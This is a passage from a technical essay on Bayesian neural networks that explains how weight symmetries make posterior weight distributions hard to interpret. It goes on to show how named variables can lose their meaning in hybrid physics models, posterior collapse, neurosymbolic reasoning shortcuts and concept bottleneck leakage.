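All eight versions predict a change of −0.42 at a dose of one, and they agree at every other dose too. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) cites a 1992 theorem that tanh networks have no other equivalent versions under certain conditions. This network meets those conditions because none of its weights is zero and its neurons differ in steepness.

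Now give all four weights the same normal prior with a mean of zero. The density of this prior doesn't depend on a weight's sign or on which neuron it belongs to, so it is the same for all eight versions. The likelihood is the same too, because the versions make identical predictions. The posterior must therefore have the same symmetries:

$$p(w_1, v_1, w_2, v_2 \mid D) = p(-w_1, -v_1, w_2, v_2 \mid D) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[w_1 \mid D] = -\mathbb{E}[w_1 \mid D] = 0.$$

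The same reasoning applies to the other three weights and to any data $D$, no matter how many patients they come from. In a network built from the four posterior means, all weights are zero, so the network predicts that the drug has no effect at any dose.

The rest of each distribution is hardly more informative. With unlimited data, $w_1$ is equally likely to be 2, −2, 0.5 or −0.5, which gives it a standard deviation of 1.46, and $w_2$ has exactly the same distribution. A doctor who read these numbers might think that a lot was still uncertain, even though the drug's effect would be known exactly.

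The digit classifier's neurons replace negative totals with zero, so it has no sign symmetry and its weights need not average to zero. But its 1,024 hidden neurons can be arranged in any order, and the number of possible orders has 2,640 digits. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2024) point out in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that, as a result, all the neurons in a layer have the same posterior distributions for their incoming weights. The weight from the 400th pixel to the 17th neuron has the same distribution as the weight from that pixel to the 18th. Such a distribution can contain information about the pixel, but not about what distinguishes the 17th neuron from the others. For example, if a corner pixel is blank in every training image, the posterior for its weights is the same as the prior.

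### What a prior would have to contain

The standard normal prior on the Bayesian digit classifier's weights amounts to a belief that about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2. A programmer could use the same prior for a network that classifies chest X-rays or birdsong. The uniform prior on the coin's bias was just as vague, but it was a belief about the coin, which someone who had inspected the coin could have disputed.

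In the drug example, a prior based on pharmacology would give the weights a meaning. Suppose pharmacologists know that the drug acts on two receptors, that the first raises blood pressure and the second lowers it, and that both respond more strongly to larger doses. Then $w_1$, $v_1$ and $w_2$ must be positive and $v_2$ must be negative. Only version 1 in the table satisfies these conditions. With this knowledge in the prior and enough data, the posterior means approach 2, 1, 0.5 and −3, and a doctor could read the 2 as the sensitivity of the first receptor.

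The formula, the data and Bayes's rule are the same as before, so the meaning comes entirely from the pharmacology. With that knowledge, a distribution over a parameter can be part of an explanation. But nobody has comparable knowledge about the digit classifier's 814,090 parameters, and explaining a larger network would require far more of it.

In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues defend the normal prior against the charge that it is meaningless. They argue that if only the function matters, a prior should treat equivalent versions of a network alike, and the normal prior does this for permutations and sign changes. That is a good reason to use it for prediction, but a prior that treats all eight versions alike can't help anyone tell which neuron corresponds to which receptor.

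### Spare neurons

The digit classifier's hidden neurons use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$. For any positive number $c$, $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Because of this scaling symmetry, a neuron with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 has the same effect as one with weights of 2 and 0.5, or 1,000 and 0.001.

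A normal prior limits this freedom, because its density depends on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for weights of 1 and 1, and 4.25 for weights of 2 and 0.5. Under a standard normal prior, the second pair has about a third of the first pair's density. The most probable version is the balanced one, in which the incoming and outgoing weights are equally large overall. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights used in ordinary training, corresponds to this prior. In experiments by Laurent and colleagues, small image classifiers trained with weight decay never reached the balanced version, because the remaining pull towards it was weaker than the random noise in training.

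Permutations produce a very long list of equivalent versions, but it is still a list. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that spare neurons turn it into a continuum. The simplest case is a network with two hidden neurons that has to learn the function $\max(0, x)$. One neuron with weights of 1 and 1 would be enough. The two neurons can share the work by giving the first a share $c$ and the second the rest:

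$$\sqrt{c}\,\max(0, \sqrt{c}\,x) + \sqrt{1-c}\,\max(0, \sqrt{1-c}\,x) = \max(0, x).$$

If $c$ is 0.25, the first neuron has weights (0.5, 0.5) and the second has weights (0.866, 0.866), so they contribute a quarter and three quarters of the output. Any other $c$ between 0 and 1 gives the same function. The squared weights add up to 2 for every $c$, so the density of the prior doesn't depend on $c$ either.

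Unlimited data would therefore determine the function completely without determining the share. According to Rügamer, the posterior shrinks to a set of permuted points if the network has no spare neurons, but it never shrinks to points if there are spare neurons. Rügamer's formula gives the shares a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to one. All its parameters equal $(p+1)/2$, where $p$ is the number of inputs. With one input and two neurons, every share is equally likely, and the average weight is 2/3, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A network built from these averages computes $2 \times (2/3)^2 \max(0, x)$, or about $0.89\max(0, x)$, which is 11% too low for every positive input even though the data determine the correct function.

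With more inputs, the shares become more equal, as Kobialka and colleagues note in their slides. With 784 inputs, two neurons that split one job would each typically have a share within about 0.02 of one half. The weights are then less uncertain, but their size depends on how many neurons share the job. Two equal copies each have weights 71% as large as the original's, and four copies have weights half as large. So a small weight from a pixel might mean the pixel hardly matters, or that several neurons respond to it in the same way.

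Rügamer tested the formula on simulated data from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons. The fitted networks had 5 to 40 hidden neurons and learned from 64 to 16,384 examples. The shares closely followed the predicted distribution. The exact results cover only the balanced versions of networks with one hidden layer and a normal prior. A fixed normal prior makes unbalanced versions less probable but never rules them out, however much data there is. The full posterior is therefore even more spread out than the formula implies, and without spare neurons it doesn't quite shrink to points either.

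Some methods for training a network on one task after another use a weight's uncertainty to estimate its importance, then protect the weights that seem important for earlier tasks. Rügamer found that the extra variance from spare neurons distorted these estimates and made the updates too restrictive. Correcting for it helped the network adapt to new tasks.

### Averaging the weights of digit classifiers

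An earlier experiment, in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry* (Xiao, Liu and Bamler, 2024), showed what happens when someone takes posterior means literally. It used a handwritten-digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons and 1,000 sets of weights drawn with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that many researchers consider the most accurate for Bayesian networks.

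The sampled networks' combined predictions were right on 98.43% of test images. A single network made from the average of their weights was right on only 28.06%. Xiao and colleagues then aligned the sampled networks by reordering each one's neurons to match those of an arbitrarily chosen reference network as closely as possible. The average of the aligned weights gave a network that was right on 92.25%.

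The large improvement suggests that permutations caused most of the loss in accuracy. Matching did not recover all of it, perhaps because the method works less well on networks that differ in how well they fit the data. A true average over the whole posterior would do even worse than 28%, because all 512 hidden neurons would have the same incoming and outgoing weights and the network would work as if it had only one.

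In the same study, variational inference, the method that Baudart and colleagues used for their digit classifier, produced posterior means that scored 98.04% on their own. The means scored well because variational inference usually settles near one of the many equivalent versions, so the score doesn't show that the weights were well determined.

Fitting a network twice shows that its individual weights have no fixed meaning. In *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors*, Rossi, Singh and Hannagan compared two variational solutions for the same data. The solutions made similar predictions with different weights, and a solution partway between them could not model the data. After the hidden units of one solution were reordered to match the other, the solutions in between worked well. The same pattern appeared in larger image classifiers, where this alignment removed nearly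 all of the loss in performance.

### Weights that look as if there were no data

Kobialka and colleagues studied how the posterior changes as a network gets larger. They began with a network that can only draw a straight line through the origin:

$$f(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m v_m\, x.$$

The data determine only the slope, which is the sum of the products $w_m v_m$. Suppose the slope is known to be exactly 1, each weight has a standard normal prior, and there are 100 neurons. Each of the 200 weights then has a mean of zero and a variance very close to 1, almost exactly as in the prior. The data's only noticeable effect is a covariance of $1/100$ between the two weights of each neuron, and these 100 covariances add up to the slope.

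So a table of means and standard deviations for all 200 weights would look as if nobody had collected any data. The information is in how the weights vary together, which the table doesn't show.

They found something similar in realistic networks, using up to 10 million posterior samples. As the networks grew, the distributions of individual weights came to resemble the prior, especially in the middle layers. The distributions in the first and last layers kept more distinctive shapes. The networks had still learned from the data, since they predicted well and their weights were correlated in intricate ways.

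Variational inference can lose this information altogether, because separate normal distributions for each weight can't represent correlations. Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues, in *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets*, describe a further problem with the evidence lower bound, the quantity that variational inference maximises. If the posterior has $N$ well-separated equivalent peaks, an approximation that covers only one of them scores about $\log N$ lower than one that covers them all. The difference is about 2.1 for the eight versions of the drug network and can reach 6,078 for the digit classifier's permutations. It disappears if all the peaks coincide, which happens when all the weights have the same distribution, centred on zero. The method is therefore biased towards solutions in which most weights contain no information from the data.

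Kurle and colleagues demonstrated this with 128 noisy points from a wavy curve. A standard network with five layers of 32 neurons fitted the points badly. When they added fixed connections between layers, which stop the neurons from being interchangeable, the network fitted them well.

Another solution is to make the approximation cover all the permutations. Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) did this in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* and obtained a closer fit to the true posterior and better predictions. But an approximation that treats all permutations alike gives every neuron in a layer the same distribution, which makes the more accurate posterior less useful for interpreting the weights.

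### Can the symmetries be removed?

Requiring that $w_1 > w_2 > 0$ is an easy way to remove the symmetries of the drug network, because only version 1 satisfies it. With enough data, the posterior means then approach 2, 1, 0.5 and −3, and a network built from them works. Researchers have similar rules for larger networks, such as ordering neurons by their offsets or aligning them with a reference network.

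This undermines the second premise of the argument but doesn't give the weights a real-world meaning. The rule makes neuron 1 "the steeper one", just as ordering the sparrowhawks by wing length made group 1 "the one with shorter wings". This numbering happens to match the pharmacologists' because the receptor that raises blood pressure is also the more sensitive one. For a drug with the opposite pattern, the same rule would reverse the numbering. Aligning a digit classifier with a reference network makes its 17th neuron the one most like the reference network's 17th neuron, but nobody knows what that neuron stands for either.

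Removing every symmetry from a ReLU network is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues describe hidden symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling. For example, the weights of a neuron that never activates can change without affecting the output. When a network has more neurons than it needs, removing the symmetries also requires choosing how to divide the computation among them.

Alignment is still indirectly useful for explanation. If researchers discover what a neuron does in one network, alignment can help them find its counterpart in another and check whether it does the same thing. It can also make the uncertainty of individual weights more informative. After aligning their samples, Xiao and colleagues found many weights whose standard deviation was still close to 1, the value in the prior, which they interpreted as a sign that the network didn't need those weights. When they used these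 uncertainties to decide which weights to remove from a separate set of networks, those networks lost less accuracy than when the decision was based on their own uncertainties.

### Priors that switch weights off

A more serious objection comes from priors that allow a weight to be exactly zero. A spike-and-slab prior first decides at random whether to include a weight. If it does, the weight comes from a normal distribution, and otherwise it is zero:

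$$p(w \mid \gamma) = \gamma\,N(w;\, 0, \tau^2) + (1-\gamma)\,\delta_0(w).$$

Here $\gamma$ is 1 if the weight is included and 0 if not, and $\delta_0$ puts all the probability on zero. The posterior gives the probability that each weight is included, and researchers can delete weights for which it is below one half.

*Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues, 2025) combines this prior with direct connections from the inputs to every layer. If the true relationship is linear, the method can remove all the hidden neurons and leave a linear formula. On handwritten digits, it reached 97% accuracy with 935 weights, about a thousandth of the number in Baudart and colleagues' classifier. Researchers can follow the remaining paths from inputs to outputs to see which inputs the network uses. They can also calculate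 exactly how much each input contributes to a particular prediction, without a separate tool that approximates the network.

This does make the network easier to explain, so the second claim is too sweeping if it means that no prior on weights can ever help. It works because each input has a known meaning and a fixed position. Whether any path connects a patient's age to the output doesn't depend on how the hidden neurons are numbered. Knowing which inputs the network uses can be valuable to a doctor when they are age, blood pressure and smoking, but learning that it uses the 400th pixel of an image is much less helpful.

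The weights along the path remain as hard to interpret as before, although there are far fewer of them. Correlated inputs can also make the probabilities misleading. If a data set records body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the network needs only one. The posterior could then give each a probability of about one half, even though temperature is essential. An approximation that ignores dependencies between weights may arbitrarily select one.

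### Priors on functions

Other researchers accept that weights have no useful meaning and put their prior knowledge elsewhere. The documentation for the software package *laplax* (2025) states that a good prior on weights is virtually impossible to formulate because weights are not interpretable. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) recommends instead expressing beliefs about the function that the network computes.

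The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Its user chooses a kernel, which specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. A common choice for inputs $s$ and $t$ is

$$k(s, t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(s-t)^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

If $\ell$ is 1 mg, the drug's effects have a correlation of 0.61 at doses 1 mg apart and only 0.01 at doses 3 mg apart. A pharmacologist can judge whether this is reasonable. Other kernels describe functions that repeat every week or every year.

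A normal prior on the weights also implies beliefs about functions. In a very wide network, it becomes equivalent to a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the shape of the neurons' response. But nobody chose that kernel to suit the problem. Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, therefore work in the opposite direction. They start with a kernel that the user has chosen and give the weights $\theta$ the prior

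$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac12 \langle u_\theta, S^{-1}u_\theta\rangle\right),$$

where $u_\theta$ is the function that the network computes with those weights and $S$ contains the covariances from the kernel. The expression in the exponent lowers the probability of functions that would be unusual for the chosen Gaussian process. A network with random weights from this prior behaves approximately like a random draw from that process.

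Function-space priors are useful when people know something about how the predictions should behave. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026), for example, uses one to make a ship's predicted motion change smoothly. A sailor could understand and criticise that assumption, but not a normal distribution over the weights.

A prior on functions makes a model's assumptions easier to explain by avoiding any statement about what individual weights mean, so the weights become no easier to interpret. In the formula of Alberts and Bilionis, the prior depends on the weights only through the function $u_\theta$. All eight versions of the drug network compute the same function, so the prior gives them exactly the same density. Unlike the normal prior, it doesn't even make the balanced version of a ReLU neuron more probable than an unbalanced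 one.

### What the distributions are good for

Bayesian neural networks do provide predictive uncertainty, a measure of how far a prediction can be trusted. Baudart and colleagues list this among the advantages that Edward and Pyro offered in 2018. The symmetries that make the weights unreadable do not affect the average score of the sampled networks, because all equivalent versions of a network give the same scores. Kurle and colleagues note that exploring one of the distribution's equivalent peaks is enough for prediction.

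The spread of the predictions has two sources, which the law of total variance separates:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w]\big)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Suppose two images could each be a 1 or a 7, and let $y$ be 1 if the image is a 7 and 0 otherwise. For the first image, every sampled network gives a 7 a probability of 0.5, so the total variance is 0.25, all of it noise. For the second, half of the networks give a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The average is again 0.5 and the total variance is again 0.25, but now 0.09 is noise and 0.16 is disagreement between networks. The first image is probably ambiguous in itself, and a clearer scan might help. The networks haven't learned to classify the second from the training data, so more examples like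 it should help. A single network's output of 0.5 would not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

The spread of the weights is a poor guide to how much to trust a prediction, and the range of predictions is a better one. For the drug network with unlimited data, the disagreement between predictions is zero at every dose, but $w_1$ still has a standard deviation of 1.46.

A small number of networks can be enough to give useful predictive uncertainty. In Kobialka and colleagues' experiments, prediction quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 separate runs of the sampler. Xiao and colleagues also trained five ordinary networks from different random starting points and combined their predictions. The combined predictions chose the same digit as the 1,000 sampled networks on 99.3% of test images. Averaging the five networks' weights without alignment, however, reduced accuracy from 98.7% to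 86.4%.

Such estimates still depend on the model and on how well the software approximates the posterior. Kurle and colleagues repaired a network with fixed connections, and it fitted its data well, but they thought its uncertainty away from the data was still not good. Even an accurate estimate can show a doctor that a diagnosis is doubtful, but not which symptoms or diseases account for the doubt.

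## How named variables can lose their meaning when a network is attached

When a neural network only links a named variable such as "disease" to the data, nobody needs to interpret the network's weights, because the variable is supposed to supply the meaning. But training adjusts the network and the estimate of the variable together, and usually rewards only accurate predictions or reconstructions. If the network can achieve these without using the variable, or by using it to represent something else, the variable can stop matching the concept it is named after.

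### When the network does the variable's work

Scientists often know part of an equation. The angle $\vartheta$ of a frictionless pendulum obeys $\ddot\vartheta + \omega^2\sin\vartheta = 0$, where $\omega$ sets how fast it swings. A real pendulum also loses energy to friction, and something may be pushing it. Takeishi and Kalousis (2021), in *Physics-Integrated Variational Autoencoders for Robust and Interpretable Generative Modeling*, built a VAE whose decoder combines the known equation with a network $f$ for whatever the equation leaves out:

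$$\ddot\vartheta + \omega^2\sin\vartheta + f(\vartheta, z) = 0.$$

The encoder infers $\omega$ and the network's own latent variables $z$ from a recording of the pendulum.

The network can also compute a sine. If the true value of $\omega^2$ is 4, the model can set it to 1 and let the network add $3\sin\vartheta$. The sum is the same, so the predicted motion is also the same, and no recording can show that 1 is wrong.

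Takeishi and Kalousis simulated pendulums with friction and a driving force, and tested three versions of the model on 1,000 recordings. These are the average errors over 20 runs:

| Model | Error in the angle | Error in $\omega$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equation only | 1.55 | 0.232 |
| Equation and unrestricted network | 0.370 | 1.04 |
| Equation and restricted network | 0.363 | 0.229 |

Adding an unrestricted network made the reconstructions much better but more than quadrupled the error in $\omega$, to 1.04. That is very large, since $\omega$ was about 2.15 for one of the test pendulums. The restriction penalises the difference between what the full model generates and what it generates with the network switched off, so training favours a network that adds only what the equation can't explain. The researchers also generated artificial recordings from the equation with known values of $\omega$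 and trained the encoder to recover them. Together, these measures brought the error in $\omega$ back to the level of the equation alone without making the reconstructions worse.

Such a restriction has to suit the model. When the network's output is added to the equation, training can penalise large outputs. The right penalty is less clear when the network transforms the equation's output, for example by turning angles into pictures. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, proposes a more general method, based on the assumption that a network can make up for a wrong physical parameter only if its weights are so finely tuned that a small change would ruin the fit. Each training step therefore shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes the predictions worse, and computes the update from there. This favours solutions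 that still fit well after small changes to the weights.

One test used measurements from a real wind tunnel, where the model predicted air pressure from the settings of two fans and a hatch. With ordinary training, the error in the physical parameter was 0.696, and the best version of the new method reduced it to 0.019. The prediction error fell only from 53.1 to 50.9, so someone who checked only the predictions would hardly have noticed that the parameter was badly wrong. Takeishi acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee the correct value, because the simplest correction the network can make is not always the true one.

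### A regression with a network beside it

Statisticians face the same problem when they add a network to a regression. They may want the coefficient $\beta$ to show how much an outcome rises with $x$, while a network $g$ handles everything more complicated. If the network also receives $x$, then for any number $c$

$$\beta x + g(x) = (\beta - c)\,x + \big[g(x) + cx\big].$$

A model with a network attached can make the same predictions with different coefficients. *deepregression* (2021), which describes a software package for such models, demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated points and a true slope of 2. Ordinary regression estimated the slope at 2.01. When a network was added, the estimate fell to 0.91, presumably because the network had learned the rest of the slope.

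Orthogonalization corrects this problem by removing from the network's contribution everything that a straight line in $x$ could explain. With this correction, the estimate in the same example was 2.00. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that orthogonalization makes the coefficient identifiable.

Applying the correction throughout training can make the network learn badly. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) instead trains the network without restrictions, then fits a straight line to its output and moves that line's slope into $\beta$, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. On the Airfoil benchmark, the squared prediction error was at least 113 when the correction was applied during training and at most 14 when it was applied afterwards. Neither version is useful when the regression has more variables than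 there are observations, because the regression could then reproduce the network's entire output, and all of it would be attributed to the regression variables.

Orthogonalization determines the coefficient by convention, much as analysts choose a rotation in factor analysis. For example, if the true relationship is $y = x^2$, the best straight line has a slope of 1 when $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 2 when $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The coefficient correctly summarizes a particular sample, but it is not a fixed property of the thing being studied.

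### Testing a hybrid model on new conditions

How much a network reduces identifiability depends on the equation and on where the network enters it. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) identifies broad classes of hybrid models that are theoretically equivalent to a model in which a network replaces the whole equation. But Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, found that replacing part of a model of chemical reactions with a network sometimes has remarkably little effect on identifiability.

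If the true parameter is unknown, researchers can test the model under conditions it hasn't seen. In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2026) inferred a pendulum's latent variables from one recording and used them to predict its motion from a different starting position. Takeishi and Kalousis's restricted model had a squared error of 0.027 when reconstructing the original recordings, but 1.74 when predicting the new ones. Its estimates of $\omega$ were reasonable, but the network's own latent variables were the weak point, with a correlation of only 0.59 with the true friction and driving force.

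Ye and colleagues solve this by giving the model a few other recordings of the same pendulum while it learns. This reduced the error on new starting positions to 0.069 and raised the correlation to 0.99. Their theory requires data from at least seven different pendulums in this case, and the correlation passed 0.85 once there were seven. The method requires knowing which recordings belong together, although in a test on a real pendulum, pairing each recording with the ones just before it was enough.

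A wrong parameter matters most to someone who plans to change the thing it describes. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) points out that a learned term can compensate for errors in the known equations, so a good fit no longer tests those equations. A clinic's hybrid model of how patients clear a drug might predict well at the usual dose, then predict badly when a second drug slows the clearance. *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026) describes its inferred parameters as "effective" ones that help the model predict, and warns against reading them as estimates of the true values.

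### When the decoder ignores the variable

A hybrid model with the wrong $\omega$ still uses $\omega$, but a flexible decoder can stop using a latent variable. Researchers call this posterior collapse because the variable's posterior becomes the same as its prior for every data point.

Suppose a model of sparrowhawks first draws a bird's sex, with a 60% chance of male, then draws a number $w$ from a normal distribution that may depend on sex, and finally uses a network to turn $w$ into a wing length. The modeller hopes that males and females will get different distributions of $w$. But the network can produce both humps of the wing-length distribution from a single standard normal distribution by turning values of $w$ below 0.25 into male wing lengths and values above it into female ones. The variable called "sex" then has no effect on wing length, so the model gives a bird with a 241 mm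 wing the same 40% probability of being female as a bird with a 199 mm wing. This solution fits the data exactly as well as the intended one.

Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, describe a more general version of this example and prove that the posterior collapses if and only if the probability of the data doesn't depend on the latent variable. The proof is an application of Bayes's rule:

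$$p(z \mid x) = p(z)\,\frac{p(x \mid z)}{p(x)}, \quad\text{so}\quad p(z\mid x) = p(z) \iff p(x \mid z) = p(x).$$

Wang and colleagues produced a collapse in a linear model without a neural network or variational inference, using an accurate sampling method and a high level of noise. Collapse therefore requires neither neural networks nor the approximations in variational inference, though many researchers had blamed them. Variational inference can still make collapse worse, because the evidence lower bound penalizes any information that a latent variable carries. If the decoder does equally well without the variable, the bound is highest when the variable carries no information.

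Their remedy is a decoder that always gives different data distributions for different values of $z$. They build it from the gradients of convex functions. In one dimension, the slope of a bowl-shaped curve keeps increasing from left to right, so it never has the same value twice.

The researchers measured the share of latent variables whose inferred values varied noticeably between data points. For pictures of clothing, the share was 10% with a standard VAE and 100% with the new model, which also fitted unseen pictures better. For Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the share rose from zero to 70% with about the same fit. The new model is slower to train, because training time may grow with the square of the number of parameters instead of in proportion to it.

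Requiring a decoder to produce different data for different values of a variable guarantees that the variable has an effect, but not that the effect matches the variable's name. A decoder that gives hawks labeled "male" the longer wings would meet this requirement, even though female hawks usually have longer wings.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

In another design, a neural network predicts concepts from an image, and a human-written rule determines the answer from those concepts. This is one form of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic. The rule is easy to understand, and it can guarantee that an answer is consistent with, say, traffic law. The training data usually include the correct answers but not the concepts, so the concepts are latent variables.

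Suppose two switches control a staircase lamp, which is on when exactly one switch is up. This rule is called exclusive-or. A network takes photographs of the two switches as input and has to classify each switch as up (1) or down (0). The only training label is whether the lamp was on.

| True positions | Positions with both flipped | Lamp in either case |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Off |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | On |
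| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | On |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Off |

A network that mistakes every "up" for "down" and every "down" for "up" gets the lamp right every time and every switch wrong. More photographs would not help, because the table already covers all the possible cases. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut and show how to count them. Let $\alpha$ be the translation from true concepts to predicted ones, and let $r$ be the rule. The number of translations that get every training answer right is the number that satisfy

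$$r(\alpha(g)) = r(g) \quad\text{for every combination of concepts } g \text{ in the training data.}$$

For the switches, the network can translate each of the four true combinations into either of the two combinations that give the same answer. There are therefore $2^4 = 16$ possible translations, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, the network sets the first concept to 1 exactly when the lamp is on and always sets the second to 0, so the network computes the answer and the rule only copies it.

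If the network has to read each switch from its own photograph, only two translations remain, the correct one and the one that flips both switches. Marconato and colleagues call this separation disentanglement. They tested it on a version of the task with three binary concepts, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of them are 1. They kept only runs with almost perfect answers, 30 for each of three neurosymbolic methods. All the runs without disentanglement had learned shortcuts, and none of the runs with it had.

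That result probably depends partly on the number of concepts. A network that reads every concept in the same way can only flip all of them or none. Flipping three concepts changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the answers would be wrong and training would correct the mistake. With two concepts, the answers would still be right after flipping both, so training wouldn't remove the shortcut.

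Shortcuts also appear when the training data leave out some combinations. In another experiment, networks learned to read two handwritten digits by training on their sum, but saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Odd and even digits could exchange meanings without changing the sums. Even with disentanglement, one method scored 99.3 out of 100 for its answers and 0.2 for its concepts.

No single remedy was enough in this experiment, although some combinations worked well for two of the three methods. Training on two tasks at once was more effective. On a different set of digit pairs, one method's concept score was zero when it learned only sums and 99.8 when it learned sums and products together, because few wrong readings satisfy both rules. However, this approach requires finding a second task that uses the same concepts.

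The danger is greatest when people reuse the concepts. Marconato and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops whenever it should. But if engineers install the same network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when there is a pedestrian ahead. In tests on real driving scenes with 21 concepts, a model trained without concept labels scored 71.4 for its actions but 39.4 for its concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

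### Removing reasoning shortcuts

Requiring that the original input can be reconstructed from the concepts rules out the translation that always sets the second switch to 0, because that translation loses information. But it still allows flipping both switches, since a decoder can learn to draw "up" as "down". *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports shortcuts that remained possible under this requirement in the task with three binary concepts, and shows that in general the answers alone can't identify the correct concepts.

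*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the problem to symmetries in the rules, much like those that let hidden neurons change places. The paper shows that ruling out simple swaps is not enough, with a case where a longer cycle is still possible, such as 1 becoming 2, 2 becoming 3 and 3 becoming 1.

A few labelled examples can break the symmetry, but only if the network generalises from them correctly. One labelled pair of photographs reduces the 16 translations for the switches to eight, because the other three combinations are still free. If the network reads each switch separately and in the same way, a single labelled photograph leaves only the correct translation. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses prototypes to get more from each label, and its theory assumes that examples of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal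 representation. With one labelled example per concept, it raised the concept score of a standard method from 4% to 96% on a task with digits and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric patterns. The gain depends on the clusters, which may be less distinct for a concept such as "the road is clear".

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) counts a translation as a shortcut if it gets even one combination of concepts wrong. By that standard, a score of 96% does not rule out a shortcut, so users need to know which concepts account for the errors.

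### Extra information in concept scores

If missing concept labels cause shortcuts, one answer is to label every concept. Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020 for data of this kind. One network predicts named concepts from the input, and a second component predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In the notation of *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025),

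$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

A model for identifying birds, for example, might first predict wing colour and beak shape, then the species. A user can see which concepts led to the answer and correct any that are wrong.

The weakness is that $\hat c$ usually contains scores between 0 and 1, which can carry more information than a yes or no. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". It could give young people a score of 0.95 if they wear that team's shirt and 0.75 if they don't. Both scores mean "young", so the concept is perfectly accurate. But the second component can learn to treat 0.95 as a sign of the shirt, and a user would see "young" as the reason the model predicted "male". Researchers call this leakage.

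The way the two components are trained affects how easily this happens. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes the three methods that Koh and colleagues outlined:

- In joint training, both components learn together, so the first can learn to send the second extra information. Margeloiu and colleagues showed in 2021 that leakage occurs here.
- In sequential training, the first component learns the concepts and then stays fixed while the second learns from its scores. Mahinpei and colleagues later found leakage here too. The first component has no incentive to hide anything, but its scores still reflect other features of the image.
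- In independent training, the second component learns from the true concept labels. These are only ever 0 or 1, so it has no chance to learn what 0.95 means.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy achievable from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow 70% accuracy and a model reaches 85%, the leakage is 15 percentage points. This measure can miss leakage in a weak model, which may use hidden information and still score below 70%. Correcting a concept's value by hand, such as changing 0.75 to 1, can also reveal leakage. The correction should improve the answer or make no difference, but in a leaky model it can make the answer worse because it overwrites the hidden information.

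*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs using concepts that software had discovered. One of its measures of leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. The standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. A design that represents each concept with a list of numbers scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108, the highest of the four. The ranking is uncertain because each design was trained only once, but the results don't suggest that adding probabilities makes concepts purer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that representing concepts with lists of numbers, which researchers introduced to improve accuracy, tends to increase leakage.

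The fourth design scored 0.002, and its concepts contain no hidden information about the answer, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from those concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model predicts the answer from its concepts.

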